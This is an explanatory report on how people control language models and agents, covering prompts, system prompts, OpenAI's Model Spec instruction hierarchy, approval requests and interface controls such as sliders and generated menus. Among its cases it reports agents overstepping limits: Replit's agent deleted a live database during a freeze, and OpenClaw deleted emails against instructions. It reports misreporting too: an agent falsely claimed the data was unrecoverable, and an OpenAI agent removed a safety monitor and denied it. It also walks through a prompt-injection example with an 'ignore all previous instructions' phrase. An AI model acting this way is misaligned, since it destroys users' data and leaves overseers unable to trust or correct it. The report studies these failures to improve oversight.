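# Human control of language-model systems through prompts and interfaces, and how much control different users and tasks require

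## What it means for a person to control a language model

A large language model is a computer program that takes in text and produces text in response. Developers train these models on very large collections of writing, then train them further to answer questions and follow instructions. ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini are the best-known products that run on them. People steer these products mostly by writing a *prompt*, the text that tells the model what to do. A prompt can be one line in a chat window or ten pages of directions. Most products also have a *system prompt*, which contains standing instructions from the developer or the company that deploys the model and comes before anything the user types.

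"Prompt" can mean the instructions a person gives a model, but software makers also use the word for the small dialog in which a program asks a person to allow or deny something. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) calls these dialogs "permission prompts", as many products do. Because the two meanings are often confused, *approval request* is a clearer name for the dialog.

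A model by itself only writes text. An *agent* is a model with tools that let it carry out steps as well as describe them. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) lists memory, web browsers and a computer interface among the usual tools. Each use of a tool is a *tool call*. The model writes a short text that names the tool and gives the details, such as the recipient and body of an email. The software around the model then runs the tool and adds the result to the model's input, and the cycle repeats. Many products do this through the Model Context Protocol, a standard way for an agent to list and call the tools a service offers. Yan points out that a program can sit between the agent and the service and inspect each call before it runs. That program can allow the call, block it, or ask the person to approve it.

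Suppose an office assistant of this kind has access to a company's mailbox, files and bank account, and a user asks it to find the printing firm's latest invoice, draft a reply, and pay the invoice. The agent searches the mailbox and opens the attachment. Both steps are *lookups*, tool calls that retrieve information and should change nothing. It then writes the draft and submits the bank transfer. The transfer is an *action* because it changes something outside the conversation. Sending the reply would be *overreach*, a step beyond what the task authorized, because the user asked only for a draft.

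Suppose two people type the same request. One is a bookkeeper who has paid this printer every month for years and knows roughly what the bill should be. The other started the job on Monday, has never seen one of the printer's invoices, and is not sure who in the company is allowed to approve a payment.

### Getting what one wants from the system

Writers on AI use "control" in several ways. The glossary of *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) defines it as what a person does to make a system behave as desired, namely monitoring it and intervening where needed. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (Chin, Chiodo and colleagues, 2026) defines it by the result, as the ability to set goals that are plausibly attainable but not a foregone conclusion, and to achieve them reliably.

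They list four conditions for control. The person must be able to set and change goals. There must be a working loop of sensing, deciding and intervening. Interventions must be strong and quick enough to deal with whatever gets in the way. The parts of the system must not work against the main goal. A bookkeeper who learns of a wrong payment a week later fails the second condition, however clear the original instruction was. Chin and colleagues add that control always depends on who holds it and at what level. The bookkeeper may control a given payment while the company's owner has lost track of what the assistant spends in a month.

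*Controllability* can then mean how reliably a person can get a system to do what they want, and keep it from doing what they do not want. Vafa, Bentley and colleagues (2025), in *What's Producible May Not Be Reachable*, give the first half of that definition a mathematical form. Let X be all possible outputs and S the outputs that a particular model can produce. Each user has a scoring rule that says how good any output would be for their purpose. Write best(X) and best(S) for the highest score available in each set, and "got" for the score of the output the user actually ends up with. Then:

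best(X) − got = [best(X) − best(S)] + [best(S) − got]

The first bracket is the producibility gap, the loss from what the model cannot write at all. The second is the steerability gap, the loss from the user's failure to get the best thing the model can write. The bookkeeper may not get the reply they have in mind even if the model can write it.

To measure the second gap alone, Vafa and colleagues had a model rewrite a news headline in a particular style. They then asked people to get the same model to produce that rewritten headline again, within five attempts and without using its words. The model had already written the headline, so it was able to produce it. Other people who rated the results were very satisfied only 17% of the time, and the last attempt was better than the first only about half the time. The models date from 2024, so the percentages are weak evidence about current products.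 The distinction between the two gaps still holds, because a more capable model closes the first but not necessarily the second.

Vafa and colleagues note that a model that could produce only one output would be perfectly steerable but useless. Similarly, an agent that never acts would meet the second half of the definition, because it never overreaches, but it would get nothing done. Yan therefore scores permission designs separately on the share of overreach they block and the share of required actions that still get done.

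### The feeling of control, and the person in the loop

The evidence is against measuring controllability by asking users whether they feel in control. In a survey of 153 chatbot users, *Verification Without Distrust* (2026) found an average score of 4.22 for satisfaction and 3.33 for perceived control, with only a moderate correlation between the two (0.32). So people can be pleased with the results without feeling in control. Yan's experiment suggests that they can also feel in control when they are not, since participants reported high control under all three permission designs, even the one that blocked the least overreach.

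Users can lose control of a model even when they are careful. *Losing and Reclaiming Control* (Yan, 2026) reconstructs 30 incidents from public complaints about three coding agents, which write and run software. In one incident, a developer using Google's Gemini CLI had written rules that forbade the agent to delete a branch, a separate line of work in a software project. The tool listed 14 such rules as active. The agent still deleted a branch twice, because the software loaded the rules but did not apply them to the commands it used.

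Only three of the 30 incidents involved a control that the person understood correctly but that failed. In 17, the control worked as designed, but the person could not see what it covered. For example, one user's safety rules took effect only when the agent opened files with one tool, but the agent was editing them another way. Yan chose well-documented cases and coded them alone, so these counts are not failure rates. The incidents do show that a person can have good reason to feel in control and still be wrong.

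A *human in the loop* is a person who takes part in a system's decisions while it works. Companies often cite this as proof of control, but participants in the debate over autonomous weapons have long pointed out that it is weak proof. The phrase "meaningful human control" took hold in that debate after the campaign group Article 36 used it in 2013. *Human-controllable AI* (Liu and Xu, 2025) applies the idea to AI in general. It argues that a person with the right to operate a system controls it only if they also understand what it is doing, can intervene effectively, and are answerable for the result.

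*When History Overrides Intent* (2026) makes the narrower point that having the final say over whether to use an AI assistant's output does not by itself give a person control over the actions the assistant carries out. Suppose the office assistant shows the newcomer an approval request with the printer's name, an amount and an account number. The account number changed last week because the invoice is a forgery. The newcomer is in the loop but has no way to tell that anything is wrong, and presses "allow".

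### Automation and control as two scales

Control is also easy to confuse with the amount of work the person does. In 1978 the engineers Thomas Sheridan and William Verplank described ten levels of automation. At level 1 the human makes every decision and takes every action. At level 5 the computer carries out its suggestion if the human approves, at level 6 the human has a limited time to veto it, and at level 10 the computer acts alone and ignores the human. On this scale, human control decreases as automation increases. The glossary of *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) still uses this idea, grading an agent's autonomy by how often it pauses for approval.

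The computer scientist Ben Shneiderman objects that the ladder forces a trade-off that good design can often avoid. His *Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence* (2020) replaces the ladder with two axes, one for automation and one for human control. A lift is high on both. Its machinery coordinates several cars, keeps the doors shut between floors and prevents falls, while the passenger chooses the floor, sees the button light up and can follow the lift's progress on a display. Similarly, a phone camera sets focus and exposure automatically, but the user can still tap the screen to move the focus.

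Shneiderman's most detailed example is pain relief after surgery, which he describes for all four combinations. The right-hand column below applies the same scheme to the invoice.

| Human control | Automation | Pain relief (Shneiderman) | Paying the printer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | Low | A drip gives a fixed dose at regular times | The bank sends the same sum every month |
| Low | High | A machine sets doses from sensor data, which cannot capture how much pain the patient feels | The agent pays whatever invoices arrive |
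| High | Low | The patient squeezes a trigger for each dose, and a lockout prevents overdoses | The bookkeeper finds, checks and pays each bill by hand |
| High | High | The patient squeezes the trigger, software works out a safe dose, and hospital staff monitor the pumps | The agent finds the bill and prepares the payment; the bookkeeper sees payee and amount and can change or cancel it |

Shneiderman holds that some devices belong outside the last row. An airbag has to fire before anyone could approve it, and people who play the piano want to play it themselves. Too much automation and too much human control can both be dangerous. Boeing left an automatic flight-control system out of the 737 MAX manual and did not train pilots to override it. A car that lets a drunk driver start the engine gives the driver too much control.

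Shneiderman's two axes show that a system can do more of the work without the person losing control of it, but they are less help in judging whether a particular language-model product achieves this. Lifts run in standard shafts and a button for the fourth floor has one meaning, whereas a typed request to "sort out the printer's bill" has several. Shneiderman places complex, poorly understood tasks at the research frontier, and he calls for objective measures of control because none were available. The two axes do expose a mistake that is easy to make on the ladder, where an extra approval request always looks like more human control. If the person cannot judge what the request is about, it slows the work down without adding control.

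### Before, during and after the run

A person can exercise control at several points in a task, as Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026) describe in *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*. In July and August 2025 they interviewed 17 developers who used coding agents in their work, and found four kinds of oversight.

The first kind of control happens before the agent has a task. Developers adjusted the agent's settings, listed things it must never delete, and kept a file of standing instructions about the project. Some spent a lot of time on this, while others left everything at the defaults. Several felt they had little say over what the agent then did, and one could not choose the model because another team had set it up.

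The developer and agent then draft a plan together, and the developer divides the job into small pieces or writes a crucial fragment of code to show what is wanted. The hard part is knowing how much to spell out, because a colleague would fill in many details that an agent gets wrong unless the prompt states them.

Most participants never followed the agent's reasoning as it worked, and those who looked did little more than glance at it. Dhanorkar and colleagues suspect this was because the tasks were small and the short runs left little to watch. One developer found that redirecting an agent did not get it back on track, and preferred to stop it, rewrite the prompt and start over.

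The developers talked most about reviewing the agent's code after it was written. Some read every line, at least when the code was going into a larger product. They found this slow because they had not written the code themselves, and because each correction could lead to changes elsewhere and meant reading everything again.

Twelve of the 17 interviewees worked at Microsoft, as did the researchers. The interviewers asked about the time before, during and after a run, so the sequence partly reflects their questions. Other work supports the broad sequence. In *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed 115, and also found that people set limits in advance, follow the work as it happens and review it later. In *LLM-Based Human-Agent Collaboration and Interaction Systems*, a literature review, Zou, Huang and colleagues (2025)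 sort human feedback into the same three phases.

The invoice example has all four moments too. The company can cap payments and restrict them to known suppliers. The bookkeeper can agree with the agent on which of two similar invoices to pay, watch the steps, and check the bank statement afterwards. But that last check is less useful here than in software, because a developer can usually review code before it reaches a customer, while the bookkeeper sees the bank statement only after the money has gone. Even with coding agents, people often noticed problems late in Yan's incidents. None of the 30 reports describes a person noticing the problem before the action began, and in 16 the person noticed only after the damage.

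### The claim that control should vary

If control takes effort and some of it comes too late to help, it makes sense to use it where it matters. A common piece of design advice is therefore that the control a person needs depends on the stakes, on whether the system takes actions or only looks things up, and on who the user is.

The idea that human control should depend on the stakes has the longest history. In *Walking a Tightrope*, Hung, Ben Rim and colleagues (2023) called early on for systems that leave final control with the human user in high-risk fields such as law and medicine. Liu and Xu propose three tiers: AI may decide alone on routine, low-risk work, propose decisions under human supervision at moderate risk, and only assist a human decision-maker at high risk. Practitioners already reason somewhat like this. Those whom Salerno and colleagues studied weighed an action's scope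 and risk, its fit with the task, the environment the agent ran in, and their own familiarity with the agent.

Applied to the invoice, the advice means taking more care with a bill for $40,000 than with one for $40, taking more care with the transfer than with the search, and guiding the newcomer more closely than the bookkeeper. Each part of this common-sense advice could still fail. The person has to recognize high stakes at the moment of decision, and a forged invoice looks routine. A search changes nothing, but it may turn up colleagues' salaries or private messages that the task gave the agent no reason to open. The person who most needs protection is also often the one least able to use the controls. The bookkeeper can answer an approval request for the printer's payment at a glance, while the newcomer has no way to know the right answer.

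## Written instructions as a means of control

The bookkeeper and the newcomer both direct the office assistant by typing to it, but the model's input also includes standing instructions from the company that built the assistant and the text of every email and invoice it has opened. The effect of a user's instruction depends partly on how the model ranks it against this other text.

### How instructions reach the model

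The software around a model stores a conversation as a list of messages. In OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), the company's public description of how its models should behave, every message has a label for its source: OpenAI, the application's developer, the user, the model, or a tool. The application attaches these labels, and the model cannot change them. The software then breaks the messages into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and feeds them to the model as one sequence.

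An ordinary email program can display a message that reads "forward this to everyone" without acting on it, because the program keeps the text of messages separate from its own commands. A language model has no such separation. The company's rules, the user's request and a stranger's email are all text in the same sequence, and any of them can affect what the model writes next.

Developers train the model to rank its sources of instructions. *Who Controls the Conversation?* (Neumann, Pi and Singh, 2026) reproduces an example from research published in 2024, in which a user asks whether the Philadelphia 76ers won last night's basketball game. The model searches the web, and one of the results contains an instruction to ignore all previous instructions and email the user's conversation history to an attacker. The system message ranks highest, followed by the user's message, the model's own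 output, and the search results. A model that has learned this ranking reports the score and ignores the attacker's instruction. This protection depends on what the model has learned, since the software does not remove the attacker's instruction before the model reads it.

### Who can write at each level

OpenAI reorganized the Model Spec on October 29, 2026, around five values. The company treats faithfulness to what people intend as the foundation. The other four are limiting harm, being honest and open, helping people decide and act for themselves, and taking care over the work and the people it affects. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) summarizes how the company divides up control. OpenAI sets the boundaries, developers direct their applications within them, and users direct the model's work subject to both. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates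 Its Model Spec*, compared the old and new versions and found the "chain of command", OpenAI's name for the ranking, fundamentally unchanged. The 2025 version sets out these levels:

| Level | Who writes at it | Who can override it | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Root | OpenAI, only in the Spec and its detailed policies | Nobody | Do not help anyone build a biological weapon |
| System | OpenAI, in the Spec or in messages it adds | OpenAI | Extra safeguards for younger users |
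| Developer | The company that builds the application | OpenAI | "Discuss only this company's suppliers" |
| User | The person using the application | OpenAI and the developer | "Draft a reply to the printer" |
| Guideline | OpenAI, as defaults | Developers and users, even by implication | Do not swear, unless the user asks for a realistic pirate |
| No authority | Tools, quoted documents, the model's own earlier messages | Does not apply | An invoice that reads "pay today" |

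The standing instructions that most people call a system prompt belong to the developer level in this scheme, because OpenAI reserves the word "system" for its own messages. OpenAI also sets some defaults at the developer and user levels, and only an explicit instruction overrides them.

To decide which instructions to follow, the model should collect every instruction in the Spec and in the unquoted text of the messages. It should then discard any that conflict with the wording or evident purpose of a higher-ranked instruction, any that a later message at the same level replaces, and any that look like mistakes.

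Suppose the developer has instructed the assistant not to pay any supplier whose account number changed in the past month. The newcomer types "pay the printer today", and the forged invoice contains a request for payment to a new account. The developer's rule outranks the newcomer's request, which has some authority, and the request in the invoice has none. The model should therefore decline to pay and explain that it cannot.

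The ranking protects the newcomer here, but it can also work against users. OpenAI acknowledges that users may not know the developer's instructions exist, and that users and developers may have different goals. It gives developers wide latitude because it expects that overly restrictive products will lose out to competitors. That reasoning is weaker when an employer chooses the assistant for its staff.

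The October 2026 revision also moved a default instruction that matters for agents from root level to user level, where a user can explicitly override it. The instruction is to control side effects and tell the user about them. Mowshowitz was sorry to see the change, but relayed the view that it makes no practical difference, given what users could already do.

### Why prompts are hard to write

The ranking determines which instruction applies, but someone still has to write an instruction that produces the right result. In the best-known early study of this problem, *Why Johnny Can't Prompt* (2023), Zamfirescu-Pereira and colleagues watched people without AI expertise try to improve a chatbot by changing its prompt. Participants tried ideas as they came up without testing them systematically, drew general conclusions from too few results, and expected the model to take instructions the way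 a person would.

Models are much better now, and prompts that failed in 2023 often work, but some of the difficulty remains. Participants in Vafa and colleagues' study often failed to improve on their first headline, and even the professional developers Dhanorkar and colleagues interviewed struggled to judge how much to spell out.

OpenAI now aims to have its models work out more of what the user means. *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* argues that models should "go beyond just interpreting the specific instructions they receive" as they take more consequential actions. The revised Spec, which Mowshowitz quotes, warns against following instructions only literally, which fails in cases the user did not foresee, and against privately deciding what the user "really" wants, which replaces the user's judgment with the model's. In OpenAI's example of an angry email that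 the user might regret sending, the model can raise the concern, but it should not treat its guess about what the user will eventually decide as a decision the user has made.

Newsroom America reports that a new part of the Spec covers how the model should use past conversations and stored memories to infer what a person wants. This should help newcomers, who do not know enough to write a complete instruction, but it also makes the result harder to predict from the instruction alone. Two people can type the same sentence and get different behavior, and neither may know which earlier conversation caused the difference.

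### What users know about system prompts

Users face a similar problem with the system prompt, which affects every answer but which most companies keep confidential. Neumann and colleagues studied what these prompts contain and what users think of them, starting with 1,309 system prompts collected from company websites and public repositories. Most, 1,107, came from custom chatbots with a single purpose, such as teaching beginners German. Prompts for general-purpose products can be much longer. The nine that Anthropic had published averaged nearly 12,000 characters. The researchers sorted the contents into seven topics, including the model's role, tone, safety rules and available tools.

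They then surveyed 109 people, showing them extracts from real system prompts. About 43% already knew that such prompts existed, 45% had suspected it, and 12% had no idea. Some 89% favored some transparency, even though 73% accepted that publishing system prompts carries security risks. Respondents disagreed about its form, with 27% wanting the full text and 23% a summary.

About 79% also wanted some influence over the system prompt, but only 8% wanted to edit it freely. Setting preferences (20%), choosing among preset options (15%) and automatic adaptation (14%) were all more popular, so demand is greater for guided controls than for another text box. Nearly half wanted these controls in the product's settings.

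The survey's participants rated their own knowledge of AI at 62 out of 100 on average, and 44% used it at least daily, so they were not typical newcomers. They answered after the researchers had explained system prompts and shown them examples. The survey is good evidence that informed users object to secrecy, but weaker evidence that they would read 12,000 characters of instructions if a company published them.

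This information is useful in practice because companies can change a system prompt at any time by editing text. In July 2025, xAI edited the prompt for its Grok chatbot several times in one week, adding and removing instructions about political correctness and about whose opinions the answers should reflect. Within months, Anthropic went from permitting some sexual or violent creative writing to prohibiting graphic content of that kind. Neumann and colleagues warn that users may attribute the effects of a system prompt to the model itself. A person whose usual prompt stops working may spend an afternoon rewording it when the cause is a system prompt edit they cannot see.

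### Instructions and restrictions

A clear instruction does not guarantee the user control, even when nothing outranks it and nobody has changed the system prompt. It only changes what the model is likely to do, whereas a software restriction changes what the model can do. If the bookkeeper tells the agent not to pay anyone, the agent can still submit a payment. The bank will refuse that payment, whatever the model writes, if the agent's login can only view balances.

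In February 2026 Summer Yue, who directs research at Meta on making AI systems do what people intend, connected an agent called OpenClaw to her email. According to Windows Central's *Meta's safety director handed OpenClaw AI agents the keys to her emails*, she asked it to suggest which messages to archive or delete, and added "don't action until I tell you to". The agent started deleting messages anyway. Yue could not stop it from her phone, and had to run to the computer that hosted it and shut down its processes. Windows Central reports hundreds of deleted emails, but AI Incident Database's *Incident 1542* (2026) describes an attempt to delete them that continued despite repeated commands to stop.

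Yue explained that the same setup had worked for weeks on a small test inbox. Her real inbox was so large that it filled the model's context window, the maximum amount of text the model can take in at once. To make room, the software compacted the history into a shorter version that left out the instruction to wait. She was not certain this fully explained what happened, because she had earlier deleted every "be proactive" instruction she could find in the agent's files and thought she might have missed one.

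In *The world’s largest tech gathering is talking about ‘accountability laundering’*, Ahmed (2026) quotes Yue calling it a "rookie mistake". The mistake resembles that of the non-experts in 2023, who generalized from too few tests, but Yue is an expert and her test ran for weeks. The instruction was clear and the model had followed it many times. She could not tell from the instruction that it would stop working once the inbox reached a certain size. Ordinary chat users can run into the same problem. OpenAI notes that ChatGPT cuts down very long conversations, and that the user may not know which parts the model can still see.

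Yan cites the case as evidence that an instruction in ordinary language is not necessarily an enforced boundary. Afterwards the agent apologized and wrote that it had saved the need for approval in its memory as a hard rule. But a rule in memory is still another written instruction for the model to read. Yue had asked only for suggestions, so an email login that could read messages but not delete them would have been enough.

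A similar failure had already occurred in July 2025, when the entrepreneur Jason Lemkin was trying out Replit, a service whose agent builds software from plain-language requests. Nolan (2025), in *An AI-powered coding tool wiped out a software company’s database*, reports that during a "code and action freeze", when nothing was supposed to change, the agent deleted a live database with records on more than 1,200 executives and 1,190 companies. heise's *Artificial intelligence*, citing Lemkin's screenshots, adds that a file of standing instructions required the agent to show every proposed change and make none without explicit permission.

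When Lemkin asked what had happened, the agent wrote that it had "panicked" when the database appeared to be empty. This is weak evidence about the cause, because a model produces an explanation after the fact the same way it produces any other text. The agent also told Lemkin that he could not restore the data, but he later did.

The design of Replit's service explains more of what happened. SaaStr, Lemkin's company, wrote that enforcing a true code freeze "was simply impossible within Replit's architecture", so the freeze was only a request to the agent. Replit responded by beginning to separate the database that the agent uses during development from the one that holds live records, rather than by wording the instruction more firmly. Tom's Hardware quotes its chief executive, Amjad Masad, as saying that the aim was "to prevent this categorically". Once the databases are separate, an agent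 that runs the wrong command during development damages only test data. Replit also started work on a mode in which users can plan with the agent without putting their code at risk.

Restrictions have drawbacks too. Software can enforce a rule only if it can check whether an action breaks it. It can enforce "do not delete", but "do not send anything that would annoy the printer" takes judgment. Restrictions can also block legitimate actions, as when a login that cannot make payments prevents someone from paying a correct invoice. A restriction works only if it covers every route to the outcome, which the branch-deletion rules in Google's Gemini CLI failed to do. People therefore need instructions for most of what they want, and restrictions, including enforced approval requirements, for the few outcomes they cannot accept.

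### Whether better models solve the problem

Both incidents involved older models, and newer ones follow instructions better. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) reports that the company's models have become broadly more compliant over time, based on test scenarios that cover as many of the Spec's requirements as possible. OpenAI attributes a small part of the improvement to judging older models by newer rules and considers the rest genuine.

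OpenAI also explains why its models' behavior still differs from the Spec. Training can lag behind changes to the Spec or accidentally teach the wrong behavior, and it cannot cover every situation in real use. A model can also give the right answers in training for the wrong reasons, then behave differently in new situations. In *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values*, Constantin (2026) reports that in October 2026 OpenAI still said its models did not fully reflect the Spec. A week earlier, the company had disclosed that one of its agents removed a safety monitor and then denied it.

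How much the remaining gap matters depends on how many steps an agent takes. Let *p* be the chance that it breaks a given instruction at any one step, and *n* the number of steps. If the steps are independent, the chance of at least one breach is:

1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ

An agent that breaks the instruction once in 1,000 steps has a 63% chance of doing so at least once in a run of 1,000. If a newer model cuts the rate to one in 100,000, the chance falls to about 1%. That may be good enough for sorting files that the user can restore, but not for a transfer that could empty the company's account. The bookkeeper also has no practical way to measure a rate as low as one in 100,000 before relying on it.

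The steps were not independent in Yue's case. If her explanation is right, compaction removed the instruction from the model's input for every later step, so even a model that followed instructions perfectly could not have followed this one. The software around the model has to prevent this by keeping the instruction in the input throughout the run.

Better instruction-following is most useful when the user can see the result before it takes effect. If the draft message to the printer is too blunt, the bookkeeper can ask for another, and a model that reliably follows the second instruction gives the bookkeeper most of the control the task needs. But such a model will also follow the developer's instructions more reliably, including those that limit what the bookkeeper can do.

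Restrictions also work better when the model follows instructions reliably, because few restrictions block every route to what they prohibit. Mowshowitz points out a new instruction in the October 2026 Spec that the model should not get around a prohibition by delegating the task or acting indirectly. An agent that finds its access to the live database blocked should stop and report it, but one that follows instructions less reliably may look for another way in.

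## Buttons, menus and sliders in place of free text

Even when a model follows instructions well, the user still has to write them. A *guided control* is a button, menu, slider or similar element that sets part of the model's instructions for the user. For example, a bookkeeper whose draft message to a printing company is too blunt can type "warmer, but not gushing", or move a slider marked "friendly" and read the result.

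Buttons, menus and sliders might narrow two gaps between people and machines that interface researchers described in the 1980s. The *gulf of execution* lies between what a person wants and an instruction that would produce it. For example, a newcomer may sense that a draft is wrong without knowing what to ask for instead. The *gulf of evaluation* lies between the result and the person's understanding of it. If a bookkeeper asks for a reply that is shorter, friendlier and firmer about the deadline, and the new version leaves out the invoice number, the bookkeeper can't tell from the screen which request caused the omission.

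Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *From Words to Widgets for Controllable LLM Generation*, find two problems with ordinary chat. Users resort to vague phrases such as "not that concise", and as their requests accumulate over a long conversation, users can no longer tell which request caused which change in the text. Either problem may keep users from getting something the model could have written, a loss Vafa and colleagues call the steerability gap.

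### Splitting a task into visible steps

Letting the user see and edit the intermediate steps of a task can narrow both gaps. Wu, Terry and Cai tried this in *AI Chains* (2022), before ChatGPT existed. In their main example, a user has rough notes about a colleague, Alex, whose talks have too much text on the slides, no clear structure and little contact with the audience. The user wants to send Alex a friendly paragraph with suggestions for each problem. When given the whole request in one prompt, the model wrote an impersonal paragraph that did not offer concrete suggestions for all three.

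A chain divides the work among separate runs of the same model. The model first turns the notes into a list of problems, then proposes remedies for each problem, and finally combines everything into a paragraph. The problems and remedies appear in editable boxes, so the user can delete a silly suggestion before it reaches the paragraph. The user can also reword the prompt for a single step, or add and remove steps.

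The researchers recruited 20 people at a large software company. Each did one task twice, once with a chain and once with a single text box. The task was either Alex's review or a set of French flashcards for a trip to Paris. Participants rated their control at 6.2 out of 7 with the chain and 4.5 with the text box. Two judges who did not know which tool had produced each result preferred the chain's version in 85% and 80% of the pairs.

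With the text box, people reran the model without changing anything 51% of the time, hoping for a better result. With the chain, they did this 36% of the time, and most of their edits were adjustments to what the model had already written. One participant tried to recreate the steps inside the text box, but the prompt became long and tangled, and they were afraid to edit it because they could not tell what else would change.

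Nine participants found chains more complex and harder to learn, and four had trouble seeing how changing one step would affect the final result. The researchers had designed the chains for these two tasks, so the comparison shows the value of dividing a task into well-chosen steps more than people's ability to choose those steps themselves. Still, 15 participants suggested at least one change to the chain, and 11 of them got one of their changes to work.

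The model in this study, Google's LaMDA, performed poorly when a prompt contained several requests at once. Current models can handle all of Alex's problems in one prompt, so the improvement in quality would probably be smaller today. The advantage in control depends less on the model's ability, because deleting one item from a list is still easier than explaining which part of a finished paragraph to remove.

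### Chat windows and toolbars

Most people can shorten a paragraph without a chain. Lehmann and Buschek (2024) studied how the interface changes what people ask for in small, repeated jobs like this in *Functional Flexibility in Generative AI Interfaces*. Before ChatGPT came out, they had 121 people write down how they would ask an AI to do various writing tasks. The typical answer for a task such as summarizing or translating was four or five words long.

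Ten people then used a working version to write a blog post about growing tomatoes. They could select a passage and write to the AI in a comment beside it, as they might to a colleague. Their comments averaged 1.79 words, and some shortened "extend" to "extd". Lehmann and Buschek call this shrinking of requests "regression to commands". Three participants suggested having tools to click instead.

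The design of the experiment encouraged one-word prompts. The software could only extend, translate or summarize text, so one word was enough once the user had selected a passage. The AI also could not hold a conversation, although four participants tried to reply to it. The result is therefore little evidence of how people would use a current chatbot, but it does suggest that people who repeatedly make the same request stop writing it out in full.

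Twelve other people did the same task with a toolbar that had a button for each function and a field for free prompts. They used the buttons for 64% of their requests and typed the other 36%. Their typed prompts averaged 5.59 words, about three times the length of the earlier comments, and often specified something the buttons could not, such as a summary of four to five sentences. Only one person tried to combine functions in a single prompt, but several combined them by hand, for example by translating a German passage and then extending the English version.

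Six of the twelve users wrote their own summary prompts because they disliked the summary button's output. Users accepted 43 of the 47 translations they made a decision on, but only 23 of the 47 summaries. A fixed button can fail this way because the user cannot adjust what it does. But the comparison between the button and typed prompts is not entirely fair, because an older, specialized model wrote the button's summaries, while the more capable GPT-3 answered the prompts.

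Eight of the twelve participants were unsure what to do with the free prompt field, even though most of the group had used ChatGPT for writing. Some asked for a list of examples. The buttons partly served as such a list, and participants' first typed prompts were often short commands in the same style as the buttons.

Lehmann and Buschek use these results to define *functional flexibility*, the degree to which an interface lets the user reach a model's functional space, meaning everything the model can do with a text. An empty prompt field gives the most flexibility, while a toolbar gives less but makes a few functions easy to find. More flexibility does not always mean more control, because people cannot use a function they have not thought of. The researchers suggest that developers collect the prompts people type, turn the common ones into buttons, and keep the free field for everything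 else. If the company's bookkeepers kept asking for a polite payment reminder, the office assistant could offer a button for that.

### Options generated for each request

A toolbar depends on its designers guessing what users will want. In *Dynamic Prompt Middleware*, Microsoft researchers Drosos, Williams and colleagues (2025) instead had a model create the controls after reading the user's request. They first surveyed 38 employees at a large software company, most of whom used AI tools regularly, and showed them a mock-up with a fixed set of options for adjusting an AI's explanations. Nearly 90% considered flexible control over explanations important. Many wanted the options to change with the task, but they also wanted the AI to respond predictably, and those two wishes can conflict.

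The resulting system is called Dynamic Prompt Refinement Control. In the researchers' example, a user pastes in a long spreadsheet formula and asks for an explanation. A model uses the request to create three controls, for the level of detail, the focus and the learning objective. Each has several choices, with one already selected. The software adds the selections to the user's prompt as text, and a model writes the explanation. The user then changes "Basic" to "Advanced" and "Applying the Formula" to "Troubleshooting", and the system rewrites the explanation after each change. The user can also type "I want to control the structure" to get a new control, or pin an existing one so that it applies to later requests.

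Sixteen people compared this system with one that showed the same six controls for every request: the user's expertise, the length, the AI's role, the type of explanation, the starting point and the tone. Each person did three tasks with each system, such as understanding a piece of code or a text about climate change, and had up to seven minutes per task. These are their average ratings on seven-point scales:

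| Rating | Generated controls | Fixed controls | Statistically significant? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The controls were effective | 6.44 | 5.81 | Yes |
| I needed more control | 2.75 | 4.44 | Yes |
| The tasks were easy to complete | 6.00 | 5.75 | No |
| The tasks were mentally demanding | 2.44 | 2.25 | No |

When asked directly, participants preferred the generated controls, averaging 2.81 on a scale from 1 (generated) to 7 (fixed). But they were about equally confident with both systems that they could answer questions about the material, and the researchers did not test whether they could. On a task that involved explaining Python code, participants rated the fixed controls as more helpful.

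The statistical evidence is also weaker than it looks in the table. The researchers compared the ratings there using a test meant for two separate groups of people, although the same 16 people rated both systems. They made many comparisons, so some could be significant by chance. They did not test an ordinary chat window, so the experiment is not evidence that either set of controls is better than typing.

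Participants' most common difficulty was predicting what an option would do. One participant found that changing the expertise level also changed the number of examples. Another saw no difference between "beginner" and "intermediate" until they allowed a longer answer. Several coped by clicking through the options to see how the text changed. This trial and error narrows the gulf of evaluation, but it is practical only because a new explanation takes a few seconds and does no harm.

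Microsoft later released the system as open-source software called Promptions. According to Microsoft's *Promptions helps make AI prompting more precise with dynamic UI controls*, developers can add it to any chat product. The company still lists two of the participants' problems as open questions: how to make an option's effect clear, and how to keep a growing number of controls manageable.

### Sliders that change word probabilities

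Promptions works by adding text to the prompt, so selecting "Advanced" has roughly the same effect as typing it. Users who want a slightly more advanced response still have to ask for it in words. Malleable Prompting, which Zhang and colleagues presented at the user-interface conference UIST in November 2026, lets users set the degree.

The user writes a prompt, such as a request for a funny blog post in three paragraphs that compares two phones and includes a table. The software picks out the phrases that express preferences and turns them into controls inside the prompt. "Funny" becomes a slider, "three paragraphs" becomes a number the user can raise or lower, and the request for a table becomes an on/off switch. A phrase that names one of several alternatives, such as the feature to compare, becomes a menu. The user can also select any other phrase and choose a control for it.

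The menus and numbers simply replace words in the prompt. The sliders and switches instead change how the model chooses each word. A language model writes by giving every possible next word (strictly, every token) a probability and then picking one. To find out what "funny" contributes, the software runs the model with and without that phrase and compares the probabilities. Let *p*₀ be a word's probability without the phrase, *p*₁ its probability with the phrase, and λ the value of the slider. The adjusted probability is proportional to:

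*p*₀ × (*p*₁ / *p*₀)^λ

The software then scales the results so they add up to 1. At λ = 0 the phrase has no effect, and at λ = 1 it has the effect it would have in an ordinary prompt. Higher values exaggerate that effect. The slider runs from 0 to 3 in steps of one half. When there are several sliders, the software multiplies in a factor for each.

Suppose the bookkeeper wants an informal reply to the printer, and the model can open it only with "Hello" or "Hi". The probabilities are 80% for "Hello" and 20% for "Hi" without the word "informal" in the prompt, and 50% each with it. The ratio *p*₁ / *p*₀ is therefore 0.625 for "Hello" and 2.5 for "Hi". With the slider at 2, the formula gives 0.8 × 0.625² = 0.3125 for "Hello" and 0.2 × 2.5² = 1.25 for "Hi", which scale to 20% and 80%. The chance of "Hi" rises to 94% with the slider at 3 and is 33% with it at 0.5. The software makes the same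 adjustment at every word, so the tone of the whole message shifts.

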